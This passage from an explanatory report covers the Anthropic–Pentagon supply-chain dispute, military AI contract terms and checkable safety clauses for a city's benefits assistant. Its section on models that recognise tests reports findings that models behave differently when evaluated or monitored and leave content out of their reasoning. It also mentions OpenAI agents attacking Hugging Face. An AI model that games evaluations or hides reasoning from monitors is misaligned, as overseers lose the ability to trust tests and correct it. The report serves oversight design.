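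The evidence for the designation was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but the company provided unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, even though the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

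The court also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier. Its ruling therefore protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but gave the company no right to a contract containing its limits.

### The appeals court's decision of 25 September

Anthropic's other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found "ample support" for the department's view because Anthropic built restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

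The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Eugene Volokh's extract from the opinion in Reason, shows that the judges relied heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and the department acted only when the company refused a contract term. The California court drew the opposite conclusion from much the same dates, because nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law did not authorise the action.

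Under the majority's reasoning, openly disclosed restrictions built into a model count as evidence that the product may be unreliable, so suppliers may have a reason to leave them out of products for the military. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. Its members have an interest in limiting the department's power, but the concern is reasonable.

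On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

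The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now, but it is much narrower than Hegseth's first announcement. In the California case, the government conceded that he had no statutory basis for banning all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said the designation in that case did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

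### Terms that other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). By May the department had announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The eight included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

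| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Where the safeguards sit | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses allowed by its policy | Both uses prohibited | Usage policy that partners accepted, plus training | Description in court records |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Weapons limit tied to law and department policy; no intentional domestic surveillance | Contract, filters that OpenAI runs, and its staff | Extracts that OpenAI chose |
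| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight | Contract, and filters that the government can have changed | Press reports |
| SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft and others | Lawful use | None published | Not known | General announcements |

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit could shrink if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons but not for the general phrase about law and policy.

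On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Covering bought data closes an important gap, since a government can buy data that it might otherwise need a warrant to collect. But because the ban applies only to intentional surveillance, it does not address one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user meant it to.

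OpenAI has a better chance of detecting a breach than Anthropic had, because it runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety filters, and has engineers with security clearances working with the department. But filters can't always detect the purpose of a request, so a request to match names across two databases may look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, as Anthropic could presumably have done.

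OpenAI claims its deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract. Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The two companies are competitors, so neither is a neutral judge of whose terms were better. On the published evidence, OpenAI's arrangement is better for detecting violations, but Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer.

Google seems to have kept less control. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and one of its researchers, Alex Turner, criticised the contract's "aspirational language". Under the reported terms quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. These details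 come from an article in The Information, and Reuters could not verify them, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Google and OpenAI both put safeguards in their products, but the effects could be very different because OpenAI can tighten a filter when it sees misuse, while the Pentagon can reportedly ask Google to loosen one. A city buying an AI assistant should therefore ask who controls the filter settings as well as which filters are included.

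### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the department as a customer. The prohibitions now do little to restrain the military, which can use other companies' models on broader terms. A supplier's limit works best when the buyer has no good alternative, or when the main suppliers all insist on the same limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

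Anthropic told the California court that its refusal could also cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if the government's measures took full effect. A large developer with many private customers may survive such losses, but a small company that sells benefits software to a few councils would probably drop the clause.

Still, Anthropic also had bargaining power. In April it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and held talks with senior White House officials about working together. According to press reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model. The government apparently wanted the model enough to keep dealing with a company it had labelled a risk.

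The dispute also shows how quickly a buyer can change its mind about a safety term. The two prohibitions survived the change of president in January 2025, and the new administration signed the $200 million agreement with them in place. Seven months later, it used Anthropic's refusal to drop them as grounds for excluding the company. A city could also drop its safety requirements after an election. The risk is highest when a contract comes up for renewal, or when one side wants to use the system for something new.

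Secrecy weakens these terms further. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, but outsiders can embarrass a party that breaks it if they know what it promised. Much of the wording of these contracts is unpublished, and much of the work is classified. A soldier or an engineer who saw a use that looked wrong might not be able to tell whether it broke the contract.

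One dispute can't show how ordinary AI contracts fare. Most buyers cannot invoke national-security laws, and few suppliers can afford two lawsuits against the US government. The parties also went to court over the designation, not over a breach of the two prohibitions, so no judge had to decide what "mass surveillance" meant or what Anthropic could recover if the department had carried it out. In an ordinary city purchase, the more common danger may be that both sides find a safeguard inconvenient and drop it. If a council and its supplier agreed by email to stop reviewing refused claims by hand, the claimants probably wouldn't find out and no court would hear about it.

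## Writing AI safety requirements that can be checked

A council and its supplier would find it harder to drop a safeguard by email if somebody outside the benefits office measured it on set dates. The best evidence that measurement changes suppliers' behaviour comes from electricity maintenance in Rome and factory pollution in Gujarat. An AI assistant differs from both, which affects how much of those schemes a city can copy.

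### Products that change after the award

The supplier can remotely replace the housing-benefit assistant's model, edit its standing instructions or change the documents it searches. Service contracts have always had a similar problem. An electrical contractor, for example, can send a different crew every week.

Software is easier to recheck than a crew, because the city can run the same claims through the assistant on any day. That affects how often the city should test, but the comparison with service contracts still holds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took a similar approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week window instead of waiting for a new model.

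### Younger measures

AI safety has no standard unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide or the wage in kronor that a Swedish collective agreement sets for a cleaner. When METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on METR's own analytical choices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many methods for monitoring AI systems are also new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

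But a city buying a benefits assistant can measure something narrower than safety in general, such as the share of valid claims that the assistant wrongly recommends refusing. That measure is about as solid as anything on Acea's checklist, because benefit regulations define who is entitled to help, tribunals settle disputes, and auditors already recheck samples of British councils' housing-benefit claims each year. The comparison with older clauses is much weaker for broad properties, such as whether a model would ever deceive its users. Attaching a number to those would probably produce a precise figure with little meaning.

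### Few suppliers

A city might receive four bids for its assistant, three of them for products built on the same developer's model. This difference seriously weakens the analogy, because the city can't credibly threaten to end the contract and holds tenders too rarely to copy Acea's award rule.

The city therefore needs remedies it can use while keeping the system. It can withhold part of the monthly fee, return to an earlier version, or switch off recommendations for one type of claim while caseworkers decide those claims by hand. The last option works only if the office still employs people who can decide a claim without the system. A bidder could also offer a model with downloadable weights, which the city could run on its own servers. The developer could not then change or withdraw the model, but the city would have to find someone to fix its faults.

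### Failures too rare for a routine audit

Suppose the city tests the assistant on 500 claims and finds no severe failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.6%. The test can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.6% with 95% confidence, and in a city that handles 40,000 claims a year, that rate would mean nearly 240 severe failures. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a severe failure. The assistant could process that many claims overnight, but caseworkers would first have to work out the right answers.

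Acea had a similar problem with fatal accidents, which were too rare for counting them to be useful, so its inspectors checked for helmets and first-aid kits. This works when people know what usually causes accidents. A benefits office knows some causes of bad decisions, such as an unreadable payslip or two tenants with the same name. Its testers can include these in the claims they write, but not causes that nobody has thought of.

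Rare severe failures are therefore a weakness in the analogy, and the city should rely less on audits and more on limiting the damage. The assistant could, for example, stop automatically whenever the daily share of claims it recommends refusing rises 50% above the previous month's average. This would catch a sudden fault even if nobody understood its cause, but it would miss a gradual one.

### Models that recognise tests

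A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated work at an AI company to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and analysed whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI showed models acting differently when they were aware of evaluation or oversight.

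In December 2026 AISI reported that several of the properties that make it possible for people to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

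Some older products could also detect tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so asking the supplier may not reveal the problem.

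Testing the assistant under normal working conditions is fairly easy for benefit claims. The city can copy past claims, change the names and dates, and send them through the ordinary system during working hours. It should also have senior caseworkers recheck a random sample of live decisions. If the assistant makes errors on 1% of 500 test claims and 4% of 200 live ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the live claims may have been harder.

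A model's ability to recognise tests does far more damage to tests for severe misbehaviour, because these often rely on invented, dramatic scenarios. A clean result on such a test is therefore weaker evidence than a clean worksite inspection. The city can reduce its exposure by limiting what the assistant can do, since a system that can change payment records has many more ways to misbehave than one that only reads claims and writes recommendations. The city should also log what the system did and which version did it, because a model's own account of its reasoning is becoming less reliable.

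### Demand (a): caseworkers can override the assistant

A weak version would read: "The system shall support effective human oversight and allow caseworkers to override its recommendations." A bidder could satisfy this with a screenshot of a button. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override can be technically present but unusable because of a bad interface or time pressure. A stronger version might read:

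> No refusal takes effect until a caseworker confirms it, and a caseworker can reverse any recommendation in two steps. Before acceptance, and every three months afterwards, the city's audit team will mix 200 claims with wrong recommendations into caseworkers' ordinary work. Caseworkers must correct at least 85% of these errors. If they correct fewer while each handling no more than 20 claims a day, the supplier will redesign the screens at its own expense, and the city will withhold 10% of the monthly fee until they meet the 85% threshold in a repeat test.

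Airports check baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The planted claims would be altered copies of closed claims, and the audit team would remove them before any payment or letter went out. Caseworkers should know that the tests happen, but not which claims are planted.

The 85% is only an illustration, and the city should set its own figure after measuring how many errors its caseworkers catch without the assistant. With 200 planted errors, a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but with 30 the margin is about 13 points, which is too wide to justify withholding money. The audit team should also count how often caseworkers reverse correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

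The workload limit matters because the caseworkers work for the city. Without it, the supplier could blame every bad result on rushed staff, sometimes correctly.

The confirmation rule and the two-step reversal belong in the technical specification. They describe the product, an evaluator can check them in minutes, and a lower price should not make up for their absence. The correction rate belongs in a contract performance clause, because it depends on people who won't have used the system when the city compares bids. The city could still award some points based on a short trial in which caseworkers use each bidder's screens.

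### Demand (b): the supplier discloses test results

The weak version is "Bidders shall provide evidence of the system's accuracy, including relevant test results." It leaves the bidder to decide which results are relevant. The stronger one removes that choice:

> Each bidder will give the city's tester access to the version it proposes to supply. The tester will run it on 500 past claims that bidders have not seen, 400 of them valid and 100 invalid. The city will reject a system that recommends refusing more than eight of the valid claims or accepting more than five of the invalid ones, and will award up to 10 points for fewer wrong refusals. The tester will repeat the test on the delivered version with fresh claims. If that version fails, the city will not pay until the supplier delivers one that passes.

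The limit on wrong acceptances stops a bidder from winning with a system that approves everyone. Past decisions contain mistakes, so two experienced caseworkers should decide each test claim afresh without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle any disagreements. The city chooses and pays the tester because the Gujarat trial showed the risk of letting the inspected firm do so.

A bidder that wrongly refuses four of 400 valid claims isn't reliably better than one that wrongly refuses seven. The city should therefore award the points in wide bands, or use a larger test if it wants to distinguish between bidders with similar results.

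The two maximums belong in the specification, and the points for beating the first one are an award criterion. The repeat run belongs in a performance clause. These terms all concern the system on offer, so the city avoids the legal trouble of scoring a developer's general policies.

### Demand (c): the supplier promptly reports serious incidents

"The supplier shall promptly notify the city of any serious incident" leaves the supplier to judge what is prompt and what is serious. The stronger version defines both:

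> An incident is any fault that causes ten or more wrong recommendations, leaves a claimant without rent support for four weeks, or disables the override or the logs. The supplier will notify the city within 72 hours after anyone working for it or its subcontractors first receives a complaint, alert or test result pointing to the fault, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. It will pay £5,000 for each day of delay. A supplier that reports on time must repair the fault but will owe no penalty for the incident itself.

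Suppose a helpdesk worker receives a complaint at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and the supplier's engineers confirm the fault on Friday of the following week. The notice is due on the first Thursday if the 72 hours start with the complaint, but about two weeks after the complaint if they start at confirmation. At 160 claims a working day, the assistant would process about 1,100 between those two deadlines.

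The city's audit team would check compliance by comparing the supplier's notices with claimants' appeals and with faults that other councils report. It could also send a realistic complaint through the supplier's ordinary helpdesk twice a year and time the response. These checks would help the team judge whether a long period without notices meant that there were no faults to report.

Waiving the penalty for reported incidents lowers the cost of reporting them. Suppose reporting a fault would cost the supplier £40,000 in repairs and £60,000 in penalties, and the city has a 25% chance of discovering a fault the supplier hides. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed £400,000 to deter the supplier. Without the £60,000 penalty, it needs to exceed only £160,000, and the daily charge reaches that after 32 days. Shorter delays would still save the supplier money on average, so the city might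 prefer a larger charge for the first day.

All of this belongs in a performance clause. The supplier must also pass the duty down to the model's developer, which may learn of a fault first. Many developers won't negotiate with a small reseller, so the city could instead have the supplier's deadline run from when the developer tells any of its customers about the fault.

### Demand (d): the supplier retests before changing the model

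A weak version requires the supplier to "reassess the system following any substantial modification", and the supplier decides which modifications are substantial. The city could write instead:

> The supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its standing instructions or the documents it searches. Caseworkers will not receive the new version until the city's tester has repeated the accuracy test and the city has approved the change in writing. The system will log which version produced each recommendation. If an unapproved version reaches caseworkers, the supplier will restore the previous one within 24 hours and lose its fee for each day the unapproved one was in use.

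The clause needs two exceptions. The supplier should install urgent security fixes at once and let the city test them within five working days. Routine changes, such as the new benefit rates each April, need only a short test.

The city also has to detect unannounced changes. The tester can send the same 50 claims through the assistant every week and compare the recommendations. Many models vary slightly from run to run, so the tester must first measure the normal variation. If one recommendation in 50 usually differs, a week with eight differences is a good reason to investigate.

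The specification should require the supplier to be able to hold a model version fixed and log it, because a supplier that can't do this can't honour the other terms. Notice, testing and approval belong in the performance clause. A developer may also retire the model during the contract, so the city should be able to end the contract without charge if no replacement passes the test.

### Evaluators with inside access

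A city can test how the assistant treats rent claims, but it can't see how the developer trains its models or responds to warning signs. In autumn 2026 two of the largest developers began letting outside evaluators examine these practices from inside the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research makes the case for this access, arguing that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. It says that tests of finished models could not have caught the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

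Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the narrower agreements that followed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

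Each evaluator can publish, within limits. Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and METR's account of its first assessment give METR's terms. Apollo Research and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for Apollo and Transluce, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's.

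| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication | What it may still tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | No veto, but Anthropic may redact non-public information | Whether important findings rested on redacted evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to use what staff say | How redactions or a refused confirmation affected its conclusions |
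| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

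That trust has some basis, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Inside information can also help the company. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report.

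The OpenAI agreements drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

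The developers also choose their evaluators (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026), and some pay them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The Gujarat trial suggests that Anthropic is right. The pool would have to be large, because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

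A city can make modest use of these assessments through a performance clause requiring the supplier to send it any published assessment of the model in use, along with the evaluator's account of what it could not examine or publish. The reports could reveal dangerous behaviour or careless monitoring that testing the model on 500 rent claims would not. But none of the announced assessments concerns benefit decisions, so they can't replace the city's own test.

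A national purchasing body that buys for thousands of offices could ask for Transluce's unredacted findings under a confidentiality agreement, and it might get them. Transluce will give those findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI has already accepted that someone outside its management should read them.

### What the stronger wording costs

The stronger versions take staff time, which the city can estimate before it publishes the tender. The figures below are rough assumptions for the first year.

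| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the test claims afresh | 500 claims, two caseworkers, 30 minutes each | 500 |
| Preparing planted errors | Four rounds of 200, 10 minutes each | 133 |
| Caseworkers' time on planted errors | Four rounds of 200, 20 minutes each | 267 |
| Rechecking live decisions | 200 claims, 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

At £30 an hour this comes to £30,000, or 0.3% of a £10 million contract, not counting an outside tester's fees or the cost of fresh claims for later tests. That would be far too much for a £20,000 subscription. Housing-benefit rules are largely national, so ten councils could share one set of test claims and cut the largest item to 50 hours each. They couldn't share the planted-error test, because it measures how each council's own caseworkers use the system. A small council could run that test once a year with fewer claims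 and treat the result as a warning, with no penalty attached.

Some firms may not bid. The Swedish cleaning tenders suggest that testing the product may deter fewer firms than requiring certificates, but nobody has studied this for AI. Demand (d) is the most likely to deter bidders, because a reseller can't promise to hold a model fixed if the developer won't. The city should show firms the draft wording before the tender and ask which terms they could not accept. If only one firm can meet them all, the city could shorten the notice period or accept testing soon after a minor change, but it should keep the rule that a caseworker confirms every refusal.

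Firms that do bid will charge for the risk. If each adds £200,000 to a £10 million price, the ranking hardly changes and the city pays 2% more.

The workload limit is probably the largest cost. If each caseworker handles 20 claims a day, 160 daily claims need eight caseworkers. If the council had expected the assistant to let each of them handle 40, it would have planned for four. At the same hourly rate and 1,600 hours a year, the other four cost about £190,000 a year, over six times as much as the staff time for testing. A council that hasn't budgeted for them will be under pressure within months to give each caseworker more than 20 claims a day. The supplier would have little reason to object, because it would then owe nothing for the errors that rushed caseworkers missed.
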